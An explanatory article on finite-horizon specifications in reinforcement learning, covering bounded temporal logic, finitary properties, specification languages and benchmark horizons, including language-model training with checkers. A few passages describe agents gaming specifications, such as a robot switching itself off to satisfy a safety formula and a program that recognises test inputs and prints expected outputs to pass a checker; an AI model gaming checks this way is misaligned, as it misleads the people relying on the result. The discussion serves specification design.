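# Finite-horizon specifications in reinforcement learning: reaching targets and staying safe within a fixed number of steps

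## What a finite-horizon specification says

A finite-horizon specification is a yes-or-no requirement on an agent's behaviour that an observer can check by watching a known number of steps. Examples are "reach the loading dock within 200 steps" and "stay out of the stairwell for 500 steps". In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error in an environment it does not know in advance, and the goal is usually expressed as a sum of numerical rewards. Specifications come from formal verification, where engineers prove that a program or machine behaves as its designers intended.

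### The agent and its environment

A delivery robot on one floor of an office building must reach a dock within H steps without entering a stairwell. The floor is a grid of squares, and at each step the robot either tries to move to a neighbouring square or stays put. Its wheels are unreliable, so one move in ten sends it in an unintended direction.

The standard model of such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, define it as a tuple (S, A, P, s0). S is a finite set of states, here the squares of the floor. A is a finite set of actions, here the four moves and waiting. P gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action, and s0 is the robot's starting state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In reinforcement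 learning, the agent does not know P and learns about the floor only by driving on it.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In general, it assigns a probability to each action based on the whole history of states and actions. A Markovian policy uses only the current state, so it can perform poorly on a task with a deadline, where a good policy has to account for the number of steps left. With forty steps left, the robot does best to take the long corridor away from the stairwell, but with six left on the same square, the short way past the stairwell may be its only chance of arriving on time.

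A run is the sequence of states s0, s1, s2, … that a policy produces in the environment. Because the wheels slip, one policy can produce many different runs, each with its own probability. The theory treats a run as infinite, which lets us compare "eventually" with "within H steps" on the same run. In practice, someone stops the robot and puts it back at s0, and the steps between two resets form an episode.

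The robot's instructions refer to docks and stairwells, but the MDP contains only squares. A labelling function connects the two by labelling each state with the basic facts that hold there, chosen from a fixed finite list. For the robot, the list contains only *dock* and *stairwell*, and most squares have neither label. Since a specification depends only on labels, the same requirement applies in another building once someone labels its squares.

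### Satisfaction probability and reward

Every run either satisfies a specification or violates it. The satisfaction probability of a policy is the probability that a run of that policy satisfies the specification. Equivalently, it is the expected score of a run when satisfying runs score 1 and violating runs score 0. The agent seeks a policy that maximizes this probability, but the maximum may be well below 1 if every route to the dock passes a stairwell.

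With the usual reward objective, the designer instead attaches a number to each state, and the agent maximises the expected value of a discounted sum, r0 + γr1 + γ²r2 + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Yang (2025), in *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives*, shows how this can go wrong for a robot much like this one, which must reach a flag on a slippery grid without stepping on water. The designer gives a positive reward for the flag and a negative one for each step on water. The robot cuts through the water to arrive sooner if the penalty is too mild, and never leaves its starting square if the penalty is too harsh, because standing still is the surest way to avoid the water.

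Yang plots the exact probability of reaching the flag dry against the size of the penalty. With the reward for the flag held constant, the probability is highest for penalties between roughly −4 and −0.5 and falls close to zero at both ends of the plot. The workable range shifts when γ changes from 0.8 to 0.9, and a designer who does not know how slippery the grid is cannot work it out beforehand. The example is small, and patient tuning might well find a good penalty, but the designer would need to check the result against the original requirement, which is the specification.

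Satisfaction probability has its own drawback, which is that it measures only whether a run meets the specification. A robot that docks at step 3 scores the same as one that docks at step H, and a robot that stops one square short scores the same as one that never moved. Anyone who cares about speed has to choose a smaller H or keep a reward for it. A specification can also be expressed as a reward. Yang turns a fifteen-step version of the flag task into a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a learner built for rewards can pursue the specification itself. A "finite-horizon reward" in the usual sense is not a specification, because it adds up arbitrary rewards over H steps and gives a score on a scale.

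### Temporal operators and how to count steps

Pnueli (1977) introduced temporal logic for reasoning about programs and argued that the prevailing notions of program correctness reduce to invariance, where a property holds throughout, and eventuality, where a property holds at some later point. In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli then sorted temporal properties into the classes used below to define "finitary".

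Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for conditions on infinite runs. Its formulas combine basic facts using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four temporal operators: X for "next", F for "eventually", G for "always" and U for "until". PRISM is a program that computes the probability that a run satisfies such a formula. Its manual page *The P operator* also describes versions of F, G and U with a bound on the number of steps.

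| Formula | A run satisfies it when | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| X a | a holds in s1 | X dock: at the dock after one step |
| F a | a holds in some state | F dock: docks sooner or later |
| G a | a holds in every state | G ¬stairwell: never enters a stairwell |
| a U b | b holds in some state, and a in every state before it | ¬stairwell U dock: docks, with no stairwell on the way |
| F≤H a | a holds in at least one of s0, …, sH | F≤200 dock: docks within 200 steps |
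| G≤H a | a holds in all of s0, …, sH | G≤500 ¬stairwell: avoids stairwells for 500 steps |
| a U≤H b | b holds in one of s0, …, sH, and a in every state before it | ¬stairwell U≤200 dock: docks within 200 steps, with no stairwell on the way |

The bounded forms are abbreviations. F≤2 dock means dock ∨ X dock ∨ XX dock, and G≤2 dock means dock ∧ X dock ∧ XX dock. Yang and colleagues point out that without the abbreviation, "a holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms.

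These forms express the three most common tasks with a fixed horizon. Bounded reachability is F≤H target, bounded safety is G≤H ¬bad, and reach-avoid is ¬bad U≤H target. The robot's task is reach-avoid. It differs slightly from F≤H dock ∧ G≤H ¬stairwell, which also forbids entering the stairwell between docking and step H. The difference doesn't matter if the episode ends at the dock. But if the robot then leaves with another parcel, whoever writes the specification has to decide which of the two they mean.

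Throughout, H is the number of transitions, so a run of H steps visits H + 1 states, s0 to sH. PRISM uses the same convention. Yang and colleagues count the states needed to decide whether a run satisfies the specification, so their H is larger by one. Their example a ∧ Xa, "a holds for two steps", depends on s0 and s1, so it has H = 2 in their convention and H = 1 here. Their "100 steps" of a is G≤99 a here. Confusing the two conventions is easy and can sometimes make a task impossible. For example, if the dock is ten moves away, F≤9 dock has satisfaction probability zero under every policy.

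### Finitary, safety and guarantee

A specification is finitary if there is a number H such that any two infinite runs whose labels agree from s0 to sH either both satisfy it or both violate it. Nothing after step H can change the verdict. Every bounded formula in the table is finitary, with its own bound as H. The same H must work for all runs, so a specification is not finitary if each run reaches a verdict at some finite time but there is no common limit on that time.

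Two wider classes concern what a finite stretch of a run can show.

A specification is a safety specification if every run that violates it has a bad prefix, which Kupferman (2014) defines as a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a satisfying run. For example, G ¬stairwell is a safety specification because a run that enters a stairwell at step 37 has violated it, whatever happens afterward. The class is broader than the everyday sense of "safe". Kupferman's example is a specification satisfied by only two sequences, all zeros and all ones. Any other sequence of zeros and ones contains a change of digit, and the beginning through the first change is a bad prefix.

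A specification is in the guarantee class, sometimes called co-safety, if every run that satisfies it has a good prefix, a finite beginning that ensures the specification is satisfied however the run continues. F dock is in this class because a run that has reached the dock satisfies it whatever the robot does next.

Neither of these examples is finitary. If the robot has not docked after n steps, it may dock at step n + 1 or never dock, so the n steps do not refute F dock, however large n is. Similarly, n steps without a stairwell do not confirm G ¬stairwell, because the robot may fall at step n + 1. Long observation may still be good evidence, and in a particular building it may even be conclusive, since a robot lying broken at the bottom of the stairs will not dock. But drawing that conclusion requires knowing the transition probabilities, which the learner lacks at the outset, whereas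 the classes are defined over every possible continuation of the labels.

Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi observe in *From Liveness to Promptness* that designers tend to read F ("eventually") as "within some unknown number of steps", and that satisfying F is often unacceptable if the wait has no limit.

With the deadline added, the property is both a safety and a guarantee property. For F≤H dock, a prefix that contains a dock by step H is good, and a prefix of H + 1 states without a dock is bad. More generally, the finitary specifications are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee. The definition directly implies that every finitary specification is both. If the horizon is H, every continuation of s0, …, sH gets the same verdict, so that beginning is a bad prefix for any violating run and a good prefix for any satisfying one.

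The other direction takes more work. Assume that a specification is in both classes but that no H settles every run. Call a finite beginning undecided if some continuations of it satisfy the specification and others violate it. Then:

1. For every H there are two runs that agree up to step H and get different verdicts, so there are undecided beginnings of every length.
2. Cutting an undecided beginning short leaves another undecided beginning.
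3. The list of basic facts is finite, so only finitely many labels can come first. At least one of them must start infinitely many undecided beginnings. Choose it, choose a second label in the same way among its extensions, and continue. The result is an infinite run whose every beginning is undecided.
4. This run either satisfies the specification or violates it. If it satisfies it, the guarantee class gives it a good prefix; if it violates it, the safety class gives it a bad prefix. Either prefix would be decided, which contradicts step 3.

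So there must be some H such that the first H steps of any run determine whether it satisfies the specification. *On bounded specifications* (2001) draws the same conclusion from topology, and adds that one can identify a bound when the specification is a temporal-logic formula.

Step 3 depends on the list of labels being finite. If a customer names a deadline of n steps at the start, and n can be any whole number, then each run is settled no later than its own deadline, but no single H covers every customer. If n is capped, one H works for all of them.

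Some specifications belong to neither class. One is GF dock, "dock again and again, forever", which no finite part of a run can confirm or refute. Yang and colleagues prove that finitary formulas are the only LTL formulas for which a learner can guarantee near-optimal performance in every environment after a number of samples fixed in advance.

### Staying safe and reaching a bad state

Bounded safety and bounded reachability are two views of one quantity. A run satisfies G≤H ¬bad when none of the states s0, …, sH is bad. It satisfies F≤H bad when at least one of them is. Every run does exactly one of these, so for any policy π

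P_π(G≤H ¬bad) = 1 − P_π(F≤H bad).

The policy most likely to stay safe is therefore the one least likely to reach a bad state within H steps. Its probability of staying safe is 1 minus the minimum of P_π(F≤H bad) over all policies. A method that can minimise the probability of reaching a set of states can therefore handle safety without a separate algorithm.

Bounding the number of steps makes it possible to compare policies that would eventually fail. Suppose a careful policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering a stairwell at each step, and a careless one has a 1 in 100 chance, independently of earlier steps. Over 200 steps, the careful policy stays safe with probability 0.999^200, about 0.82, and the careless one with probability 0.99^200, about 0.13. Over an infinite run, both are certain to enter a stairwell, so both satisfy the unbounded specification G ¬stairwell with probability zero.

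Reach-avoid does not reduce to a single complement of this kind, because the robot can fail in two ways. It can enter a stairwell before it docks, or it can run out of time having done neither. Provided that no square is both a dock and a stairwell,

P_π(¬stairwell U≤H dock) + P_π(¬dock U≤H stairwell) + P_π(G≤H (¬dock ∧ ¬stairwell)) = 1.

A robot with a satisfaction probability of 0.9 fails its specification one time in ten, but this number doesn't distinguish between arriving late and falling down the stairs.

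## Which tasks can be written with a fixed horizon

A requirement is finitary if some fixed number of steps, H, is always enough to observe whether a run satisfies or violates it. "Dock within 200 steps" is finitary with H = 200. "Dock" with no deadline is not, because a run that has not docked yet could still dock later. "Dock before the battery runs out" is not finitary as stated either, since a run might never reach a dock or an empty battery. It becomes finitary once an engineer establishes that the battery lasts at most 3,000 steps and writes that number into the formula.

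Most real requirements have several parts, and a designer has to check separately whether each part can be written with a fixed horizon. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that must visit two offices infinitely often, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. These requirements have the forms GF, G and F. None of these forms is finitary, so the designer has to bound all three to get a fixed horizon.

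The formula then determines the horizon. A basic fact about the current state has horizon 0. X adds 1 to the horizon of the formula inside it, and F≤n, G≤n and U≤n add n. "And" and "or" take the larger of their two formulas' horizons, and "not" leaves the horizon unchanged.

### Patterns that fit

The arrow in the table means "if … then".

| Pattern | Formula | Robot example | H in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
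| Bounded reachability | F≤n target | F≤200 dock | 200 |
| Bounded safety | G≤n ¬bad | G≤500 ¬stairwell | 500 |
| Reach-avoid | ¬bad U≤n target | ¬stairwell U≤200 dock | 200 |
| Holding a condition for k consecutive steps | F≤n G≤k−1 a | F≤200 G≤9 dock: by step 200, begins a stay of ten states at the dock | 209 |
| Responding to each request within d steps | G≤n (request → F≤d response) | G≤500 (call → F≤20 answer) | 520 |
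| Finishing before a deadline | F≤n−1 finished | F≤599 finished: finishes before step 600 | 599 |

The bound on how long a condition must hold is easy to miscount, because ten states in a row span only nine transitions. The example limits only when the stay begins. If the robot has to complete its stay by step 200, the formula is F≤191 G≤9 dock.

The response pattern needs both of its bounds. Without the outer one, G (call → F≤20 answer) is a safety specification, so a finite run can refute it, with a call that goes unanswered for 20 steps, but can't confirm it. With both bounds, a call at step 500 can be answered up to step 520. If the episode stops at step 500, the designer should count only calls up to step 480. Otherwise the robot can fail because of a call at step 495, which it had only five steps to answer. The formula also doesn't pair answers with calls, so one answer can satisfy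 the requirement for three calls.

The designer can convert a clock deadline into a step number by fixing the length of a step. At half a second per step, "finished before five minutes are up" becomes F≤599 finished. If the deadline is an event, such as the opening of the office, the designer needs to know the latest step at which it can happen, as with the battery.

### Patterns that do not fit

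Yang and colleagues express three classic control tasks as LTL formulas, and none of them is finitary. Cart-Pole, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, is G up. Mountain-Car, in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley, is F goal. Pendulum-Swing-Up, in which the agent swings a pendulum upright and keeps it there, is FG up, which means that from some point on the pendulum always stays up. No finite number of steps can determine whether FG up holds, because a pendulum that has stayed up for 1,000 steps may still fall, and one that has hung down for 1,000 steps may still rise and stay up.

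Each of these has a common bounded version, as does GF ("infinitely often"). The bounded version is a different specification, and some runs satisfy one but not the other. In the last row, Xⁿ stands for n copies of X.

| Unbounded form | Bounded rewrite | Runs that satisfied it and now violate it | Runs that violated it and now satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F goal | F≤H goal | Those that first reach the goal after step H | None |
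| G up | G≤H up | None | Those that stay up through step H and fall later |
| GF office | G≤n F≤d office | Those that visit forever, but have d + 1 states in a row without a visit, starting by step n | Those that visit often enough through step n + d, but only finitely often in all |
| FG up | Xⁿ G≤H−n up: up in every state from sn to sH | Those that settle for good, but are down at some step from n to H | Those that stay up from step n to step H, but go down infinitely often afterward |

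A car that must reach the goal within H = 200 steps fails if it arrives at step 201, while a pole that must stay up for H = 500 steps can drop at step 501 and still count as a success. Benchmark software usually imposes the horizon implicitly, by ending each episode after a set number of steps.

Bounding the horizon can turn a satisfying run of F goal into a failing one, but never the reverse. Under any policy, the probability of F≤H goal is therefore at most that of F goal, and a policy that scores well on the bounded task scores at least as well on the unbounded one. For G, only failing runs can change, so the probability of G≤H up is at least that of G up, and a high score on the bounded task does not guarantee a high score on the unbounded one. For GF and FG, runs can change in either direction, so the bounded probability can be higher or lower than the original.

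Looser rewrites also exist, and they accept more behaviour. The formula F≤n G≤k−1 up accepts a pendulum that balances for k states and then topples well before the end of the episode. Replacing GF office with "be in the office in at least m states by step H" accepts a robot that stays there for its first m steps, then leaves and never returns.

How much a fixed horizon limits a specification depends on the task. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) say that finitary specifications are often sufficient in practice, and name reachability and bounded safety as suitable uses. They offer this as a judgement, without counting cases. Their example of a naturally infinite task is monitoring an area repeatedly. A bounded formula can specify this task for a security robot's eight-hour shift, but it doesn't require the robot to end the shift able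 to work the next one.

### Languages for fixed-horizon tasks

Plain LTL can express every finitary specification. Because the list of basic facts is finite, there are only finitely many label sequences of H + 1 states, and a writer can describe each acceptable one with nested X and join the descriptions with "or". Other languages therefore add no new finitary specifications, but they shorten the formulas. They also differ in how easily a writer can accidentally leave out a bound.

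Yang and colleagues give the example "a holds for 100 steps". Written as 100 separate terms, this formula contains 4,950 copies of the operator X, because each later term needs one more X, up to 99 for s99. The nested form a ∧ X(a ∧ X(a ∧ …)) needs only 99 in total, but a reader still has to count brackets to find the number of steps.

**Bounded LTL** puts a step bound on F, G and U, so every formula has a finite horizon H. A simulator can therefore stop each run at step H and record whether the run satisfied the formula. *Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes* (Henriques, Martins and colleagues, 2012) uses sampled runs to estimate the probability of satisfying a bounded LTL formula. An MDP needs a policy to choose its actions before runs can be sampled, so the method starts with a probabilistic policy and improves it through rounds of sampling and reinforcement learning.

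**Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL)** adds a threshold on the probability. P≥0.9 [¬stairwell U≤200 dock] requires the robot to complete its reach-avoid task with probability at least 0.9. The bounded until in the brackets is finitary, but the whole formula is about all the runs of a policy, so no single run can show whether it holds. PCTL also allows an until with no bound. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) handles bounded formulas with a form of Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how good each action is in each state. For unbounded formulas, the algorithm checks the formula and its negation at the same time to search for a suitable step at which to cut runs off.

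**Metric temporal logic and signal temporal logic (STL)** attach a time interval to each operator. G[100,150] dock requires the robot to be at the dock from time 100 to time 150, whereas plain LTL needs 100 copies of X before the condition starts. Basic conditions in STL compare a measured quantity with a threshold, as in "at least 0.3 metres from the nearest wall". STL can also score how strongly a run satisfies a formula, which is useful in training. In the grammar that Manganaris and colleagues give, an interval may end at infinity, so STL can also express an ordinary "eventually". STL describes signals in continuous time, but a run of an MDP has only one state per step, so it does not show whether the robot brushes a wall between two steps.

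**LTL on finite traces (LTLf)** has the syntax of LTL, but its formulas describe finite, non-empty sequences of labels, called traces. F, G and U apply only to states up to the last one. De Giacomo and Vardi point out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that this changes the meaning of some familiar formulas. GF office and FG office both mean "the robot is in the office in the last state", because at the last state "eventually" and "always" both refer to that state alone. G (call → F answer) is still useful and means that every call gets an answer by the end of the trace.

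LTLf formulas are evaluated on traces of any finite length, so LTLf does not fix a horizon H. A trace of 10,000 states without a dock violates F dock, but adding one more state with a dock satisfies it. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, gives the example of a philosopher who, if she wants ice cream, must eat it before it melts. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, G (wants → F eats) is enough. The formula does not need to mention melting because the trace ends at that point, but it does not limit how many steps pass before then.

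An LTLf goal becomes finitary when the designer bounds the trace length. If every trace has exactly H transitions, F dock means F≤H dock and G ¬stairwell means G≤H ¬stairwell. If a trace can stop sooner, the labels have to mark where it stops, since that can affect whether the trace satisfies the goal.

SPECTRL, which Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani introduced in 2019 for reinforcement learning, has four forms: "Eventually b", "φ Ensuring b", "φ1; φ2" for one task after another, and "φ1 or φ2". *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Bansal's earlier overview with the same title as the tutorial, gives an example whose formula reads much like its English description: the agent must reach either of two regions and then a third, avoiding an obstacle throughout.

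A SPECTRL formula does not specify the task's horizon. Jothimurugan and colleagues read "Eventually" as "within H steps", but under their formal definition, an infinite run satisfies a formula if some finite prefix of the run does. "Eventually dock" is then F dock, which is not finitary. Yang and colleagues list SPECTRL as a language for finitary properties, which is correct only when the user supplies H.

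Even with a fixed horizon H, "Eventually dock Ensuring ¬stairwell" has two readings. If only some initial part of the run has to satisfy it, the task is reach-avoid. If the full run of H steps has to satisfy it, the task is the stricter F≤H dock ∧ G≤H ¬stairwell.

| Language | The robot's task | What makes it finitary |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LTL | dock ∨ (¬stairwell ∧ X(dock ∨ …)), with 200 copies of X | Using X as the only temporal operator is enough |
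| Bounded LTL | ¬stairwell U≤200 dock | The bound on every operator |
| PCTL | P≥0.9 [¬stairwell U≤200 dock] | A bound on the until, for the part in brackets |
| Metric and signal temporal logic | ¬stairwell U[0,200] dock, at one time unit per step | A finite end to every interval |
| LTLf | ¬stairwell U dock | A bound on the length of the trace |
| SPECTRL | Eventually dock Ensuring ¬stairwell | An H that the user supplies |

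### Errors at the end of a trace

When a formula relies on the end of the trace for its bound, two errors are easy to make.

In LTLf, the formula G ¬stairwell ("always not in the stairwell") holds on any trace in which the robot is never in the stairwell, however short the trace is. A designer who wants the robot to stay out of the stairwell for 500 steps might write this formula, expecting every episode to last 500 steps. But if the robot's software crashes at step 12, the trace still satisfies the formula as long as the robot had stayed out of the stairwell until then. If the robot can switch itself off, it can satisfy the formula with certainty by doing so immediately, provided it did not start in the stairwell. Similarly, if a Cart-Pole recording stops just before the state in which the pole has fallen, the pole is up in every recorded state, so the trace satisfies G up even though the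 episode ended in failure.

The designer can fix this by requiring the full length. On finite traces, 500 copies of X followed by "true" hold only if the trace has at least 500 transitions, so conjoining this formula with G ¬stairwell rules out shorter episodes. Reachability does not need the extra condition, because an episode that stops when the robot docks already satisfies F dock.

The other error concerns "next" at the last step, where there is no next state. De Giacomo and Vardi define X a as false there, whatever a is. A writer used to infinite runs would express "once docked, stay docked" as G (dock → X dock). On a finite trace, this formula requires another dock state after each one, and the last state cannot have one. Only traces in which the robot never docks satisfy the formula.

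The usual fix is to add a second operator, "weak next". *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) defines weak next of a as ¬X¬a, and *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) explains it as "a holds in the next step or the trace has ended". With weak next, the docking rule works as intended. In *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, Bauer and Haslum study another convention that is common in planning and repeats the last state forever. X dock then holds at the last step exactly when the robot is at the dock. This convention keeps all the equivalences of ordinary LTL, including the one between ¬X a and X ¬a, which fails in LTLf.

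People also make mistakes with weak next, as Greenman and colleagues found in a survey of two classes of students who had attended lectures on LTLf and 24 people reached through a research symposium on finite-trace logics. One task was to write a formula in which a blue light is on in the first state, off in the second, and alternates after that. Nine answers used weak next throughout and so accepted a trace of a single blue state. Respondents made mistakes with strong next as well. Seven answers showed a misreading of G (red → X(¬red ∧ X red)), which no finite trace containing a red light can satisfy.

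About a third of the symposium group's formulas were wrong, as were between a fifth and a quarter of the students'. This does not show that the experts were worse than the students, because the groups answered different sets of questions, many people at the symposium were short of time, and only eleven in that group said they knew LTLf in particular. The errors are still notable because the tasks involved only a panel of three coloured lights.

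Step-bounded operators on infinite runs avoid both errors, since there is always a next state and G≤500 always covers 501 states. The episode must still be long enough to evaluate the formula. G≤200 (dock → X dock) has horizon 201, so an episode that stops at step 200 is one state too short. The designer can run the episode for one more step or lower the bound to 199.

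## How much of practical reinforcement learning already has a fixed horizon

Benchmark software cuts off each episode, so the standard tasks of reinforcement learning have a horizon H before anyone writes a formula. This makes plausible the view of Jothimurugan and colleagues that finitary specifications are often sufficient in practice. The stronger claim, that such specifications cover much of practical reinforcement learning, rests on the benchmarks and on three arguments about how people train, use and test agents, rather than on a census of applications.

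### Training, use and testing

Agents train in episodes because they need to start over many times, and a step cap guarantees that they can, even when they get stuck. Without a cap, an episode can run indefinitely in some Atari video games, a common test of learning algorithms. Breakout and Tennis do not begin until the player presses a button, and until then the episode never terminates, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation, *Environments*. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports that an emulator fault kept BattleZone going for more than 20 hours of random play, with no reward and no ending.

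Resets also help the agent learn. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained agents on five simulated robot tasks without any resets, then added random resets with a probability of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 at each step. In one task, a humanoid robot has to stand up from the floor. The best of the three reset rates raised the final reward of the learning algorithm SAC on this task by 201 percent. Recordings of another algorithm on the same task show that resets helped by moving the robot out of a small region of low-reward positions where it otherwise stayed. In a task of pushing an object to a target, resets made almost no difference. Trainers therefore often have good reason to use episodes even when the task has no deadline, so a step cap in training is weak evidence that the task has one.

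The argument from use is that deployed systems run under limits, such as a delivery's due time, a robot's battery or the budget of an agent that orders laboratory tests. Each can supply an H, but only under certain conditions. A budget limits the number of steps if every step costs at least some minimum amount. An agent that has 1,000 dollars and pays at least 20 dollars per test can order at most 50 tests. If the agent can also wait for free, it can wait forever, and the budget gives no H. A battery also gives no H if the robot can recharge it. The argument is convincing for deliveries and repairs, but much less so for systems that people install and leave running. Only a count of applications could establish which group is larger.

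The third argument comes from testing. Every test ends after finitely many steps, so whatever the tester measures has a horizon, even when the task does not. Wan and colleagues plot reward per step over the latest 10,000 steps for tasks that in principle never end. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) include tasks such as visiting two regions infinitely often in *SpecRLBench*, a benchmark for agents that follow LTL formulas. No finite run can confirm that an agent has done this, so they set the success rate of all such tasks to zero and instead report how often the agent breaks a safety rule and how often it passes a milestone in the formula.

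This argument is correct, but it concerns the evidence people can collect, not the behaviour they want. An owner who wants a robot never to enter a stairwell also wants it to stay out after a 500-step test ends. The test can refute G ¬stairwell or confirm G≤500 ¬stairwell, and the owner has to decide how much weight to give the second result.

### Horizons in standard benchmarks

Gymnasium, a library maintained by the Farama Foundation, supplies many of the standard tasks. The paper *Gymnasium* (2024) reports over 18 million downloads by May 2025. That count indicates how widely researchers use the library, but it doesn't measure how many applications resemble its tasks.

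The table lists tasks with their horizons and scoring rules. The first three rows follow the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, *Mountain Car* and *Reach* pages. For the walking robots, the scoring rule comes from Wan and colleagues and the cap from a Farama Foundation version history. The Atari cap is the default in EnvPool, a program that runs many environments at once. An asterisk marks a formula or property that is not in the documentation and is one interpretation of the task.

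| Task | Property | H | How success is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole: balance a pole on a moving cart | Bounded safety: G≤500 up, where "up" means a tilt of at most 12° and a cart still on its track | 500 (200 in an earlier version) | +1 per step |
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | Bounded reachability: F≤200 goal | 200 | −1 per step |
| Reach: move a robot gripper to a point | Bounded reachability: F≤50 near, where "near" means less than 5 cm away* | 50 by default | 0 when near, −1 otherwise; or minus the distance |
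| Walking robots: move forward as fast as possible | Bounded safety, for part of the task: G≤1000 ¬fallen* | 1,000 | Reward for forward movement |
| Atari games | A score of at least c at the end of the episode, for some chosen c* | 27,000, about 30 minutes of play | Points, by the rules of each game |
| SpecRLBench, Letter: visit letters on a grid | Reach-avoid: targets reached in order by step 75, with forbidden letters avoided* | 75 | Shares of runs that succeed, break a rule or do neither |
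| SpecRLBench, Zone: steer a robot among coloured regions | Reach-avoid, as above, by step 1,000* | 1,000 | As above |
| Language model trained with a checker | Bounded reachability: F≤L (ended ∧ accepted)* | L, the trainer's cap on tokens | 1 if the checker accepts the answer, 0 otherwise |

The language-model row is the only one whose score is a pass-or-fail result for a single run. In the other rows, a designer who wants a yes-or-no condition has to derive it from the score or from how the episode ended, and the two methods can give different results.

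Cart Pole gives a reward of +1 for every step, including the one on which the pole falls. A run that drops the pole on step 500 still scores the full 500 points but violates G≤500 up, so a full score only proves G≤499 up. A score of −200 in Mountain Car is similarly ambiguous, because the car may have reached the goal on step 200 or not at all. Any higher score proves that the car arrived in time.

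Average scores can even rank two policies in the opposite order from their satisfaction probabilities. Two versions of the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page give different reward thresholds, 500 and 475. Suppose that policy A drops the pole on step 480 in every run. It averages 480 points and clears the lower threshold, but its probability of satisfying G≤500 up is zero. Policy B keeps the pole up for all 500 steps in nine runs out of ten and drops it on step 100 in the tenth. It averages 460 points and falls short of both thresholds, but its satisfaction probability is 0.9, so it is the better choice for someone who needs the pole to stay up.

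The Reach task is harder to classify. The Farama Foundation describes it as a continuing task with an infinite horizon, in which the gripper has to move to a point and stay there indefinitely. As a formula, this is FG near. But the software ends the episode after 50 steps, which is two seconds at 25 steps per second. The formula in the table, F≤50 near, is satisfied even if the gripper passes the point and drifts away. A bounded formula closer to the description is X⁴⁰ G≤10 near, which requires the gripper to be near the point from step 40 to step 50. The number 40 doesn't come from the description, so the designer would have to choose it. The same choice arises in the Farama Foundation's *Pick And Place*, where a block has to end up within 5 cm of its goal.

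SpecRLBench comes closest to the specifications in this field because its tasks are already formulas. Guo and colleagues call one group of them "finite-horizon", but these formulas use U and F without step bounds. They belong to the guarantee class and are not finitary. The horizon comes from the maximum episode length, which is 75 steps for Letter and 1,000 for Zone. This bound has to apply to the whole formula. If a designer instead put a bound of 75 on every operator, the bounds of nested operators would add up, and the formula could allow more than 75 steps.

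If H is set to the cap, the benchmark's success rate estimates the satisfaction probability. The benchmark puts runs that reach the cap without succeeding or breaking a rule in a separate category, "others". These runs count as failures under the bounded formula, but keeping them separate distinguishes a slow agent from a dangerous one.

### Language models trained with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations with known results or requests for code that has to pass tests. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When the model ends its answer or reaches the trainer's cap on tokens, the program gives a reward of 1 or 0.

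This is bounded reachability in the following MDP. A state is the problem plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and each transition adds that token to the text. The target set contains the states in which the model has ended its answer and the checker accepts it. If the cap is L tokens, including the marker that ends the answer, the specification is F≤L (ended ∧ accepted), with H = L. The vocabulary is finite, so only finitely many texts fit under the cap. The transitions are deterministic, so the randomness in a run comes from the draw of the problem and from the policy, which is the language model.

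Both conditions in the target are necessary. A model may write the correct number partway through its working and then submit a different one. Without "ended", that run could satisfy the formula. A wrong submission also ends the episode, so the model cannot keep guessing until the checker accepts an answer.

Some models work in turns, for example by running a command, reading the result and then deciding what to do next. If each turn counts as one step, a cap of T turns gives a horizon of T. If each token the model writes counts as a step, each turn also needs a token cap, because it could otherwise go on forever. For example, 30 turns of at most 2,000 tokens each give a horizon of H = 60,000. The commands also need a time limit, because a program that never finishes would leave the run without a verdict.

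The specification concerns the checker's verdict, which may differ from what the user wants. For example, a program satisfies it by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs. The checker can also be unreliable, for instance if a test sometimes times out on a busy computer. The text alone then no longer determines whether it passes. The designer can model this by adding a final transition, in which the check succeeds or fails at random, and raising H by one.

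Some training of this kind produces a graded return instead of a yes-or-no reward. A trainer may give partial credit for each test that the code passes, subtract points for long answers, or ask a second model for a mark out of ten. Each of these setups still has a horizon.

### What a fixed horizon leaves out

In a continuing task, the agent's interaction with its environment does not divide into episodes, and all rewards matter. Wan and colleagues give inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management as examples. The designer does not control how these environments behave and so cannot reset them. Cooling a data centre, timing traffic lights and routing data through a network are also continuing tasks, because the controller takes over a running system and has to keep it running.

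A designer can divide such a task into time windows, but this changes the agent's best behavior. Suppose an agent orders stock for a shop and the designer judges it by its costs over one quarter. Near the end of the quarter, the agent does best to stop ordering, because it would pay for goods it has no time to sell. The next quarter then starts with empty shelves. The designer could prevent this by requiring a certain stock level at the end of the quarter, but choosing that level requires knowing what the shop will need in the next one.

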